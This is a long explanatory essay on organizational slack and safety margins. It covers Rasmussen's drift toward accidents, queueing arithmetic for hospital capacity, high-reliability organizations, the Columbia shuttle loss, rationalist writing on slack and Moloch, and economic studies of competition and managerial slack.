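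*Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) extended the simulation to shipping companies, whose managers ashore may not know what shortcuts overworked crews are taking. Over ten simulated years, companies averaged 8.6 accidents when managers didn't know about the shortcuts and 5.0 when they did. The researchers chose the model's values on theoretical grounds, without data from real ships, so the size of the difference means little. The simulation is still a useful check on the reasoning, because it shows that drift can follow from these assumptions without anyone being reckless.

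### Why the last spare capacity matters most

Rasmussen's map doesn't show how much harm a firm does by removing a given amount of spare capacity. Queueing theory gives part of the answer, suggesting that the harm grows very quickly as the firm approaches full capacity.

Imagine a hospital with one scanner, where patients arrive at random. Let *u* be the share of the scanner's capacity in use and *w* the average wait before a scan, measured in average scan lengths. Each patient spends *w* waiting and 1 being scanned. During one scan length, *u* new patients arrive on average, so the average number of patients waiting or on the scanner is *u*(*w* + 1). A new arrival has to wait for all of them. In the simplest version of the theory, scan lengths vary so much that even a half-finished scan has, on average, a full scan length still to go. The wait is therefore

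*w* = *u*(*w* + 1), which gives *w* = *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

| Share of capacity in use | Average wait, in scan lengths | Average wait if a scan takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 45 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 2 hours |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 hours |
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 hours |

Raising the scanner's use from 60 to 65 percent adds about 11 minutes to the average wait, but raising it from 90 to 95 percent adds five hours. The hospital would see much the same gain in its accounts from either change, since each fills another 5 percent of the scanner's time.

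The formula also gives the time to recover from a shock. Suppose the scanner can handle 20 patients a day and breaks down for one day. If 12 patients arrive each day, the hospital has a backlog of 12 and can clear 8 extra patients a day, so it catches up in a day and a half. If 19 arrive each day, it has a backlog of 19 and can clear only 1 extra patient a day, so it needs 19 days. Another breakdown during those 19 days would add to the remaining backlog.

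A real hospital with several interchangeable scanners, or with appointments that spread patients out, would have shorter waits than the one in this example at the same level of use. But as long as arrivals and scan lengths vary, waits still climb steeply when almost no capacity is left.

Cook and Rasmussen used "going solid", a slang term from nuclear power, to describe a whole hospital reaching this point. A steam boiler is manageable while it contains both steam and water, but if it fills completely with water, it suddenly becomes hazardous and hard to control. Empty beds are the hospital's equivalent of steam. If intensive care is full, the recovery room can keep a patient for a few hours, but only if it has a free bed.

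In one of their cases, a nurse near the end of an operation called the recovery room and learned that it had no place for her patient. One patient there should have been in intensive care, which was full. A patient in intensive care was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward was full too. The operating room was held up because a man on that ward, who was ready to go home, was still waiting for a relative to collect him. The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks. In another case, doctors had to cancel an operation after anaesthetizing the patient, because the intensive care bed they were counting on had not become free.

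Staff in a full hospital have good reasons to hide what slack remains. A nurse may say that an empty bed is being cleaned, or a doctor may keep a recovered patient in intensive care to hold the bed for the doctor's next patient. This protects their own unit from overload, but it keeps the rest of the hospital full, and nobody outside the unit knows about the spare capacity or can use it.

Going solid contributes to accidents indirectly, by making the point on the map move in larger jumps, because a small delay in one ward now affects every other. A margin that used to be wide enough may then be too narrow. Cook and Rasmussen acknowledged that the financial rewards can be high, since the hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients. They supported their argument with cases rather than accident rates, so it remains unclear how much additional harm patients suffer.

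### Organizations that seem to keep their margins

Some organizations have run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious failures. In the late 1980s and 1990s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids, and called them *high-reliability organizations*. According to *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), the researchers attributed these records to habits such as constant attention to small failures, a high priority on safety, and letting the people closest to a problem deal with it. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Cook and Rasmussen thought such organizations differ from others in that they know where they are on the map and keep the marginal boundary roughly still.

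Paul Schulman dealt with slack most directly. In *The Negotiated Order of Organizational Reliability* (1993), he identified the erosion of slack as a problem and described how the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California preserved it. His definition of slack included spare resources, people's freedom to act outside formal lines of command, and what he called conceptual slack, meaning differences of opinion about how the plant works and what might go wrong. At Diablo Canyon, departments with different views negotiated over how to do the work, and Schulman attributed the plant's reliability to this continual adjustment. An efficiency expert might see the same negotiations as duplicated effort. His study is good evidence that a plant can keep this kind of slack, but it covers only one plant, so it doesn't show how common this is.

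After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part spreads so rapidly to others that operators have no time to work out what is happening. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device makes the system more complex. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people shouldn't build systems with both properties if an accident would be catastrophic.

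Perrow's theory does not fit the accident record well. Leveson and colleagues point out that he placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and commercial flying is very safe. Refineries and mines, which he placed lower, have had many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' coupling partly by how often they failed, which would make the theory circular. Leveson and colleagues also object that coupling depends largely on design. Engineers can often loosen it, but they may not want to, because tightly coupled designs are usually more efficient.

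Leveson and colleagues make a similar objection to the high-reliability researchers. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. The high-reliability researchers studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert aircraft, which gave the ships what Leveson and colleagues call "essential slack". Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) add in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a peacetime carrier can cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences, but may not be able to do so in war. They found no statistics comparing accident rates in peace and war.

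If they are right, the carriers are poor evidence that a good culture can maintain a safety margin under pressure, because the carriers had plenty of slack and little pressure. Their good habits may still have helped, but a firm that copied those habits while cutting its slack would have no reason to expect the same safety record.

Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, renewed the attack on high-reliability theory, arguing that it confuses reliability with safety. A gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but it is safe only in the desert. Similarly, a crew can perfectly follow a procedure that changed conditions have made dangerous. She also writes that organizations that followed high-reliability principles "religiously" have had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, citing the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion and the 2010 Deepwater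 Horizon oil spill.

The distinction is sound, but the examples are less convincing. Leveson gives no accident rates for organizations that did and didn't follow the principles. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, she says managers at Texas City ignored warning signs and put short-term profits ahead of process safety, which is close to the opposite of constant attention to small failures. The refinery may be better evidence that a company can adopt the language of high reliability while its margins shrink.

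### The loss of the space shuttle Columbia

The space shuttle had few of the carriers' advantages. Its technology was uncertain, its budget depended on politics, and NASA couldn't easily stop flying. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank during Columbia's launch and hit the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got into the damaged wing and the vehicle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

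The shuttle's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam, but it did, and NASA had known about the problem for two decades without fully understanding or fixing it. The shuttles kept returning safely, and according to Dulac and colleagues, managers came to regard foam as a maintenance matter to deal with between flights. In Cook and Rasmussen's terms, NASA had crossed its marginal boundary many times without an accident and had moved the boundary outward.

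Foam was one of many unresolved problems. The shuttle had over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, though some had backups. At any time, NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force that allowed it to fly despite known problems, so many that a single waiver can't have been much of a warning.

Dulac and colleagues describe how the pressure reinforced itself. NASA had to justify the shuttle's cost by flying it often, and each time it met the schedule, expectations rose. Safety work delayed launches, so it was tempting to cut. The cuts had no immediate effect, so managers concluded they could safely cut more. NASA's leaders said safety came first, but before the accident they gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to the launch of Node 2, an important section of the International Space Station.

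The pressure on NASA came from Congress, the White House budget office and the agency's own promises. NASA had no commercial rival for these flights, so safety margins can evidently erode without market competition. Pressure was only part of the explanation, because NASA didn't know how much damage foam could do and might have misjudged it even with more time and money. But the schedule and the budget made NASA less likely to stop flying to find out.

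### Wide margins and visible boundaries

Rasmussen doubted that starting with a wider margin would prevent drift for long, because people adapt to it. A driver who gets better brakes may drive faster and end up about as close to a crash as before. Cook and Rasmussen quote a similar "law of stretched systems", under which people use any improvement to get more out of a system until it is again running at capacity. The system can even end up less safe than before if the new equipment gives less warning or less chance to recover once things start to go wrong.

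Rasmussen thought it more promising to find out where the boundary of safe operation lies, make it visible to the people doing the work, and let them practise coping near it. He suggested that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding excessive margins, which he thought were "likely to deteriorate in unpredictable ways under pressure". Working close to the boundary may also be cheaper. For example, an operator who knows that a reactor goes out of control at 190 degrees, and has practised bringing it back from 180 on a simulator, may be safer running it at 165 than one who runs it at 150 without knowing why.

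This is good advice where people can find the boundary without crossing it. After the Columbia accident, investigators fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and punched a large hole in it. NASA could have done that test years earlier, but somebody would have needed the time and money to investigate a problem that had never destroyed a shuttle. Making a boundary visible therefore requires slack too. Where locating the boundary is impractical, a wide margin may be the only protection available, even if it tends to shrink.

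### Whether drift can be tested

Rasmussen based his theory partly on court reports of disasters, including Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. Such reports are a poor test of the theory, because investigators who know that a ferry has sunk will look for shortcuts and find them, but might find just as many on ferries that never sank. If every organization takes shortcuts, the fact that some were taken before an accident does little to explain it.

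The theory is also flexible enough to fit almost any outcome. Researchers can attribute an accident at a firm under pressure to drift, and the absence of one to a strong enough safety campaign or a boundary that was further away than anyone thought. Simulations don't solve this problem, since their designers build the drift into the assumptions. *Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems* lists seven earlier simulations of safety. Researchers built some of them to develop theory and at least one to reconstruct the 1992 explosion at the Westray mine in Canada.

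Researchers could check some of the model's implications without waiting for an accident. Changes in working practice should more often make the work cheaper or easier than make it safer, and the imbalance should grow when budgets tighten. Protections that people seldom need should decay faster than equipment they use every day. Comparisons of accident rates between firms under more and less pressure test a related claim, but they leave out the gradual movement toward an accident.

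To catch drift early, a firm needs something to measure. Leveson argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that the usual warning signs are inadequate, and that counting leaks would not have revealed the rising risk before the major process accidents of recent decades. She proposes that engineers write down the assumptions on which a design's safety depends and then monitor whether they still hold. For the MD-80, one such assumption was that mechanics would grease the screw at least every 350 hours. Monitoring it would have given the airline a warning in 1985, 15 years before the crash. The method might also have produced hundreds of warnings about changes that turned out to be harmless, and the airline would have needed people with time to work out which warnings mattered.

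Measurement is harder still in software, where the system keeps changing. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, points out that many useful signals are shares of a total, and that shares can mislead. For example, if a team that spends 30 of its 100 weekly hours on testing grows to 150 hours and still spends 30 on testing, the share falls from 30 to 20 percent although nobody has cut testing. Whether that is drift depends on how much new software there is to test. Components are also added and removed, so a monitoring system may be out of date before the rare failure it was meant to predict occurs. Krasnovsky proposes a way to handle both problems but has not yet shown that it predicts failures.

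A convincing test would follow working practices at many organizations for years, including ones that never have an accident, and record which way each practice moved before anyone knew the outcome. Airline maintenance would be a sensible place to start, because airlines already record how often they service parts, and mechanics can measure the wear.

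## Slack in rationalist writing and how it differs from the management concept

Since 2017, a group of bloggers in the rationalist community has used "slack" to mean something closer to freedom than to spare resources. The community is a loose network of people who write online about how to reason better and, often, about the dangers of AI. According to Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias*, contributors moved to LessWrong, the community's main website, from an earlier group blog written mostly by the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

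In Rasmussen's and Dekker's accounts, margins shrink largely because people can't see them shrinking. Rationalist writers add that a margin might disappear even if everyone understands the danger, because those who spend resources on protection lose out to those who don't.

### Freedom from binding constraints

Zvi Mowshowitz introduced the rationalist usage in a September 2017 post. LessWrong's topic page *Slack* still gives his definition, the "absence of binding constraints on behavior". A constraint binds if it changes what somebody does. Suppose a regulator forbids a chemical plant to run its reactor above 170 degrees, and the plant runs it at 150. The limit doesn't bind, but it would if the managers wanted to run the reactor at 175.

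Mowshowitz values slack because it gives people a margin for error and lets them explore, plan ahead and turn down a bad bargain while they wait for a better one. He also thinks that a lack of slack leads to further losses of slack. For example, a driver who can't afford a $200 repair may lose the car, and then the job that depended on it.

Cyert and March would have recognized most of this, but Mowshowitz adds a moral benefit, which is that slack makes it easier for people to be honest. An engineer with a year's savings can report a falsified inspection more easily than one who would lose her home if fired. A plant's safety may depend on that difference, and none of the ratios management researchers use would measure it.

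Slack also frees attention. Raemon's *Slack gives you space to notice/reflect on subtle things* describes a winter when a small team took on many difficult projects at once. A friend, John Wentworth, suggested that the main point of slack was to leave room to notice and think about subtle things. Penrose had made a similar point about managers too busy running a firm to see new threats.

Mowshowitz also explains how people lose slack. He objects to the phrase "you can afford it", which people use to press requests on anyone who seems to have something to spare. Suppose a technician has ten free hours a week, and each colleague who notices asks for half of what remains. After five such requests, each modest on its own, she has less than 20 minutes left.

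If managers give extra work to anyone with free time, people learn to hide their slack by looking busy. The pressure to hide it grows when others treat slack as a sign of disloyalty. Mowshowitz borrows a fictional character, Maya Millennial, who has to show that she has committed every hour and dollar to her ambitions, because any visible reserve would suggest that she wasn't serious.

The nurses who said an empty bed was being cleaned were hiding slack for much the same reason. Mowshowitz's account suggests that openness might not work, because a safety team that publishes its spare hours invites others to claim them. But if the team hides those hours, it can't easily lend them to a colleague in trouble. A reserve that everyone can see but can use only for certain problems might avoid both difficulties.

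### Why removing a constraint can reduce slack

Readers complained that Mowshowitz's definition made slack sound like a synonym for freedom. A philosophy journal later published a 14,000-word defence of the definition, which carries Mowshowitz's name in recognition of the original idea. The defence starts from an old joke that the law forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. The law takes the same option away from both, but it doesn't affect the rich, who would sleep at home anyway.

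A person can escape a constraint by having it removed, by acquiring resources that cushion it, or by finding a way around it. Someone who buys a house is still subject to the law against sleeping under bridges, but it no longer affects them. Freedom usually refers to limits that other people impose, while slack also covers illness, deadlines and promises.

The author compares slack to a hole, whose size depends on how the things around it are arranged. The amount of slack likewise depends on how constraints fit together, so counting them is a poor way to measure it. A plant may have plenty of cash, loyal customers and every permit it needs, but only one person qualified to run the reactor at night. If that person falls ill tomorrow, more cash won't help.

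Removing a constraint can therefore also leave people with less slack, because they may then have to compete by using up what the constraint had protected. Suppose two shops each earn $1,000 a day before wages and pay $500 a day in wages. A town law makes them close on Sundays, so each is left with $3,000 a week. Then the town repeals the law. A shop that opens on Sunday pays another $500 in wages, but takes $800 of its rival's weekly earnings if the rival stays closed.

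| | Shop A keeps | Shop B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Both close on Sunday | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Only A opens | $3,300 | $2,200 |
| Both open | $2,500 | $2,500 |

Each shop earns more by opening, whatever the other does, so both open, and both end up $500 a week poorer and without a day off. The repeal gave each owner a new option but took away slack that neither had wanted to give up. A rule setting a minimum number of operators per shift could protect a plant's spare time as the repealed law protected the shop owners', even if every plant manager complains about it.

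### Moloch and the dreamtime

The two shopkeepers are in a small version of what *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) calls "Moloch", after an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. Scott Alexander, one of the best-known rationalist bloggers, uses the name for competition that forces everyone to give up something they value. Some competitors find that they can do better by sacrificing it, and the others have to follow or drop out. Once everyone has done so, they have all lost it and nobody is ahead of where they started. This can happen even if nobody wants it to, and it can then happen again with the next thing they value.

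Alexander hoped that humanity could eventually create a "Gardener", something powerful enough to restrain competition on behalf of human values. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that he was too pessimistic because he seemed to assume that people are completely selfish. It suggests that assuming people are 95 percent selfish instead would make a large difference.

That seems doubtful in the shopkeepers' case. If the first owner to open on Sunday counted 5 percent of the rival's $800 loss as their own, that would be only $40, against a gain of $300. A little goodwill might achieve more if the two expected to deal with each other for years and could retaliate, since each would then have something to lose by opening first.

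Hanson thinks the whole modern era has unusually weak pressures of this kind. *This is the Dream Time* argues that people in rich countries have "larger buffers of wealth to cushion our mistakes" than their ancestors had or their distant descendants will have, though it doesn't use the word "slack". Incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations. If income doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000, but the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Hanson concludes that growth must slow, while groups that have many children keep multiplying. Unless a strong central authority prevents it, he argues, population will catch up and most people will again live near subsistence.

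This is a version of Thomas Malthus's argument that population outgrows resources. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) accepts that Malthus's conclusion follows from his premises, given infinite time, but objects to assuming those premises. One of Hanson's readers similarly doubted that everyone would remain free to have as many children as they liked. The forecast is also too distant to show much about how long a company can keep a reserve.

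Hanson is also far less fond of slack than Mowshowitz. He thinks wealth lets people act on "crazy beliefs" without suffering for it. Fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*, he connected the essay to what he now calls cultural drift, in which weak selection lets a society's habits become steadily less suited to its survival. He wrote that he had originally given little thought to how hard and painful it might be to restore selection pressure. His "drift" is nearly the reverse of Rasmussen's, which Rasmussen blames on constant pressure to save money and effort.

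### The three-part eye

In his May 2020 essay *Studies On Slack*, Alexander applied Mowshowitz's term to evolution. He imagined a planet of eyeless animals that can evolve eyes only in three steps. Each part of the eye requires rare mutations, is useless until all three are present, and makes the animal eat 1 percent more. An animal with a complete eye would easily beat all the others. If competition is perfectly intense, no animal ever evolves one, because those with only the first part lose to those with none. If competition is mild and luck matters more, some animals with an incomplete eye survive long enough for their descendants to develop the rest.

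Alexander applied the same reasoning to the Japanese car industry. He invited corrections to his history, but as he understood it, tariffs after the Second World War protected Toyota and Nissan from American companies that were then much better at making cars. That gave Toyota time to develop a more efficient way of working. If he is right, lean production developed in a company that had a good deal of shelter from competition.

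He also warned against removing competition altogether. In his thought experiment, a few animals on a planet without competition might acquire eyes by chance, but eyes would never spread because they would bring no advantage. The best conditions lie between no competition and intense competition. Nohria and Gulati had reached a similar conclusion about company departments from survey data.

A reader of *Studies On Slack* pointed out a serious weakness in its eye example. Real evolution can go in hundreds of thousands of directions at every step, and nearly all of them produce nothing useful. Without any pressure toward an eye, animals will practically never evolve one, however much slack they have. By this argument, the small benefits of a partial eye matter mainly because they guide evolution toward a complete one.

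A laboratory that paid for every idea its staff had would face the same problem. Another reader quoted an account, probably by Bell Labs president James Fisk, of how the research company dealt with it. Scientists could follow their own interests for a while, but if the work led nowhere useful, managers eventually asked even eminent ones to change direction or leave. Bell Labs thus combined slack with selection, much as Kickstarter did when it tightened its rules for projects.

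### The shield that disappears between flares

Alexander's other example is more relevant to safety. On another imaginary planet, a solar flare occurs once in an eon and kills every animal that lacks a magnetic shield. The shield works perfectly but raises an animal's food needs by 1 percent. Alexander argues that animals without shields will take over during the long periods between flares, and that the next flare will kill nearly every animal on the planet.

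The shield is a safety margin against a rare event, and it's possible to calculate how fast the animals lose it. Suppose its cost means that shielded animals have 1 percent fewer offspring per generation. Then, after *n* generations,

ratio of shielded to unshielded animals = starting ratio × 0.99ⁿ

| Generations since the two kinds were equally common | Unshielded animals for each shielded one |
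|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 500 | about 150 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 |

Mutation stops the shield from vanishing. If one in a million offspring of unshielded parents is born with a shield, the shielded share of the population will settle at about one in 10,000. At that level, the 1 percent of shielded animals lost each generation equals the number that mutation adds. When the flare comes, 9,999 animals in 10,000 die, and the species may not recover.

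The effect of competition depends on how often flares occur. Suppose that shortly after a flare only one animal in 10,000 is unshielded. Without further mutations, the unshielded animals need about 900 generations to become half the population. If flares came every 300 generations, each would kill only about 0.2 percent of the animals, and the shield would remain almost universal. Competition therefore removes protection against rare dangers while preserving it against frequent ones, even if the rare dangers are far worse.

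This differs from the drift that Dekker described at Alaska Airlines, where people took each safe landing as evidence that less frequent greasing was harmless. Better information might have stopped them, but it wouldn't save the animals, because a shielded animal that somehow knew about flares would still have fewer offspring than its neighbours. Measurement and training could be enough when an industry's margins shrink because people misjudge the risk, but when competition shrinks them, somebody has to change what competitors gain by cutting.

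### Rules set by an outer group

Alexander thinks individuals can't maintain slack alone, because any animal that competes less hard loses. His remedy is a second layer of competition, between groups that set rules for their members. His main example is the body's cells. A cell that multiplies as fast as it can will outnumber its neighbours, as happens in cancer. But bodies also compete with other bodies, and those that restrain their cells live longer and leave more descendants. Evolution has therefore given bodies ways to control their cells, including an immune system that kills cancerous ones.

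For this to work, a group needs common rules and some way to punish members who break them. It must also do better when its members obey, and the rules must vary between groups so that better rules can spread. Alexander thinks companies often meet these conditions. An employee might prefer to watch videos all day, but a company whose employees all did that would lose to its rivals. Companies that reward useful work therefore tend to last.

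*Studies On Slack* describes an experiment in which scientists rewarded insect populations that kept their numbers low. The insects ate one another's young instead of having fewer. A reader who checked the original study, published in 1976, found that Alexander had described only some of the results. Some populations did become more cannibalistic, but others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. Selection between groups had kept numbers low, but nobody could choose how the insects did it. A company that rewards its plants for low accident figures faces a similar risk, because a plant can lower its figures by preventing accidents or by failing to report them.

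The same reader doubted Alexander's account of academic tenure, which protects established researchers from losing their jobs. Alexander suggested that universities compete to produce good research, so they should all end up adopting tenure if it helps. But the first university dates from 1088, and tenure became common only from the 19th century. It spread because teachers within the universities organized to demand it, and universities that were already centuries old adopted it.

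In hazardous industries, the remedy works better inside a firm than between firms. An airline can order its maintenance department to grease a part every 350 hours and dismiss managers who ignore the order. But the airline also competes in a market, and its order doesn't bind a rival that greases less often and sells cheaper tickets. Restraining both airlines requires an outside authority, such as a regulator or an industry body with power to punish. A similar problem can arise between countries if they compete to attract the industry. In 2014 Alexander considered an authoritarian society that suppressed harmful competition at home, and concluded that it would probably lose to foreign rivals without such limits.

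### The two traditions compared

There is no evidence that the rationalists took the idea from Cyert and March. *Studies On Slack* credits Mowshowitz with both the term and the concept. In his post, Mowshowitz recommends *The Book of the SubGenius*, the scripture of a parody religion devoted to "Slack", and *Scarcity*, a book about the effects of having too little. He also mentions project managers, who use "slack" to mean how late a task can run without delaying anything else. Management scholars, by contrast, usually acknowledge Cyert and March, as Agrawal and colleagues do in their paper on college holidays.

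The consultant Tom DeMarco's popular management book *Slack* could in principle have linked the two concepts. *Got Slack?* quotes his definition as "the degree of freedom in a company that allows it to change", which is closer to Mowshowitz's wording than to Cyert and March's. But similar wording is weak evidence of borrowing, since DeMarco and Mowshowitz may both have started from the everyday sense of slack, as in a rope that isn't pulled tight.

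| | Management research | Rationalist writing |
|---|---|---|
| What has slack | A firm or department | Usually a person, sometimes a team, a species or a whole society |
| What slack consists of | Resources beyond what the firm needs | Room to act, or weak competition |
| How to measure it | Accounting ratios and surveys, all imperfect | No agreed measure |
| Whether there can be too much | Disputed, with some evidence of a best amount | Mowshowitz worries about too little, Alexander about both extremes |
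| What removes it | Bad years, cost-cutting, debt | Other people's demands, competition |

Most rationalist writing on slack is practical advice. LessWrong lists about 40 posts on the topic, many on subjects such as rest days, burnout and keeping a Sabbath. It is easy to tell whose slack it is when it is one person's free evening, but harder in an organization. A reader of *Studies On Slack* imagined a student who learns faster from a strict tutor than from a patient one, hires strict tutors for every subject, and then collapses under the strain. The first strict tutor had worked only because the other lessons were easy. A company could make the same mistake by putting one department under pressure, seeing good results, and extending the policy to every department.

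Some of Mowshowitz's readers tried to make his concept measurable by defining slack as the distance to a binding constraint. A reactor at 150 degrees with a legal limit of 170 then has 20 degrees of slack. This works for one constraint at a time, but there's no obvious way to combine 20 degrees, three weeks and $2 million into one measure, whereas management researchers can at least compare how much cash firms hold.

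Writers in the two traditions also worry about different things. Jensen wanted lenders to force spare cash out of companies, whereas Mowshowitz tells his readers to guard their slack and fight to regain it. Some readers of *On Slack*, a 2020 post by Neel Nanda, apparently needed the opposite advice. One reader doubted that most people lack slack, given how many hours they spend on television and the internet, and Nanda replied that a few others had told him they had too much. Jensen's worry hardly applies to individuals, because someone who wastes a free evening wastes their own time, not an owner's money.

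The largest problem with the rationalists' use of "slack" is that it refers to two different conditions. Mowshowitz uses it to mean freedom from binding constraints, while *Studies On Slack* uses it to mean the absence of competition. A firm can often have one without the other. A monopoly with heavy debts has no competitors but may be unable to afford a new pump, while a new company with a billion dollars from investors can afford many pumps but must compete for every customer. One reader warned that a writer who can switch between meanings can explain almost any outcome, and suggested treating "slack" as a source of hypotheses to test. This seems right, and a test of whether pressure harms safety would need to record a firm's finances and the strength of its competition separately.

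### How far firms resemble the animals

Unlike Alexander's animals, which can't see where a partial eye might lead, people who run firms can plan ahead. If a new product will be profitable only after three costly stages, a firm can plan all three and borrow against the expected profit. Alexander recognized that money changes the problem, giving the example of an aircraft factory that earns nothing until it is complete, which a billionaire could build but an ordinary person couldn't. He said less about investors, whose purpose is partly to fund such projects for people who couldn't otherwise afford them. The eye is therefore a good model only for projects that investors can't judge or won't wait for.

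Borrowing is much less useful for funding the shield. A lender will fund a factory because it should eventually earn money, but a shield earns nothing in a normal year, and nobody knows when the flare will come. An insurer might charge a shielded firm less, which would give the firm a benefit every year instead of only when a flare comes. The insurer would have to check that the shield exists and estimate how much it helps, and competition can weaken insurers too, as Rasmussen found in shipping.

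The shield also directly reduces an animal's number of offspring by 1 percent in the model, but a firm that earns a profit of 10 percent of sales can spend 1 percent of sales on a shield and keep the other 9. Its owners may be unhappy, but it doesn't have to shrink, and how much the expense would hurt it in a real market would have to be measured. Even if shielded firms declined by 1 percent a year relative to unshielded ones, the ratio between them would fall only from 1 to about 0.9 in ten years, and the 500 generations in the calculation would take 500 years.

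Alaska Airlines more than tripled its greasing interval in 11 years, which is much too fast to be explained by careless firms replacing careful ones. Copying is a likely cause in many industries. If each year a tenth of the remaining shielded firms noticed a cheaper rival and gave up their own shields, only 35 percent would still have them after ten years, even if no firm failed.

Firms are also better placed than the animals because they can copy each other's protections. A flare strikes the whole planet at once, but most industrial accidents strike one firm at a time, and the others survive and can learn from it. One explosion might persuade 50 refineries to check the same valve. This advantage disappears if the first accident is large enough to harm everyone, or if competitors decide that the victim was unusually careless and they have nothing to learn.

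Disasters are also less likely to restore protection among firms than among the animals. The flare kills the animals with inadequate shields, but an industrial accident often kills workers or neighbours while the company survives, as BP did after both the Texas City explosion and the Deepwater Horizon spill.

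## Does competition strip firms of their buffers?

Economists have long argued that firms with few rivals are badly run. Adam Smith called monopoly "a great enemy to good management", and in 1935 John Hicks wrote that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. If they were right, competition should remove slack. But most of this research is about managers who don't have to work hard, and firms also hold slack in forms such as cash, inventory and spare hospital beds. Competition may affect each of these differently, so it could leave a firm with more of one buffer and less of another.

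### Why theory gives no single answer

*The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme* (Hart, 1983) explains how competition can leave a manager less room for slack, even if the firm's owners can't see how hard she works. The explanation depends on firms having some costs in common. Suppose a manager keeps her job as long as she delivers a profit of $5 a unit. The product sells for $100 and costs $95 to make if she works hard. Then steel gets cheaper, and with the same effort the product would cost only $85. If only her firm benefits, she can let costs drift back up to $95 and still deliver the $5. If her rivals use steel too, those that maximize profit will expand, and the price might fall to $92. She can then let costs rise only to $87, so her room for slack is $2 a unit instead of $10.

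Scharfstein (1988), in *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, showed that Hart's result depends on what managers want. Hart assumed that managers need a certain income and gain nothing from earning more. Scharfstein changed that assumption and found that competition could worsen managers' incentives. He concluded that economists did not yet understand exactly how competition affects those incentives.

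Klaus Schmidt's *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition* identified two opposing effects of competition. More rivals make a firm more likely to close, which frightens managers into working harder. But more rivals also reduce the firm's profits, so the owners may gain too little from extra effort to be willing to pay for it. Suppose a manager's effort would save $2 a unit, and firms share a market of one million units equally. The more firms there are, the fewer units each sells and the less the effort saves. The manager will make the effort only for a bonus, but will accept a smaller one if the firm might otherwise close.

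| Number of firms | Saving from effort, per firm | Bonus the manager requires | Do the owners pay for effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $2.5 million | No |
| 2 | $1 million | $0.8 million | Yes |
| 10 | $0.2 million | $0.4 million | No |

With these invented numbers, effort is highest with a few competitors and lower with one firm or ten. Schmidt gives an example with the same pattern, but also describes natural circumstances in which more competition always reduces slack. Bengt Holmström and Jean Tirole reviewed the early models in 1989 and wrote that the idea "is not as easy to formalize as one might think".

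These models are all about effort, but rivals also give a firm a reason to save, because it may need money to match a price cut or a new product. Cash is useful against almost any threat, while a spare operator helps with only a few and her wages reduce profit every quarter. This suggests that competition could increase a firm's cash while reducing its spare time, staff and capacity. If so, a firm could look financially secure while becoming less able to handle problems in its plant.

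### Takeover laws and the quiet life

It is hard to measure how easy managers have it because firms with relaxed managers differ from others in many ways. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) therefore studies a change that most managers had not chosen, the "business combination" laws that 30 US states passed between 1985 and 1991. These laws stopped a hostile buyer with a large stake in a company from merging with it or selling its assets for three to five years. Buyers often paid for takeovers by selling the company's assets, so the laws should have made managers' jobs safer.

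Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. One factory in New York might belong to a company incorporated in Delaware and another to one incorporated in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first company's managers gained protection, although both factories faced the same local economy.

Bertrand and Mullainathan made such comparisons using 224,188 yearly factory records from 1976 to 1995. After a law passed, wages in the protected factories rose by about 1 percent for production workers and about 4 percent for white-collar workers. Companies shut or sold fewer old factories but also built or bought fewer new ones, and productivity fell. The companies did not grow overall, although growth would be expected if managers mainly wanted to build empires, the motive Jensen emphasized. Instead, managers seemed to prefer avoiding difficult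 decisions.

Cyert and March count pay above what is needed to keep employees as slack. This extra pay does little for safety unless it persuades experienced operators to stay.

Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, asked whether the same laws mattered less where competition was strong. They measured competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of firms' squared market shares. A higher score means less competition. An industry of ten equal firms scores 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and one of two equal firms scores 0.5. The 10,960 firms in their sample earned an average of 7.4 percent a year on their assets.

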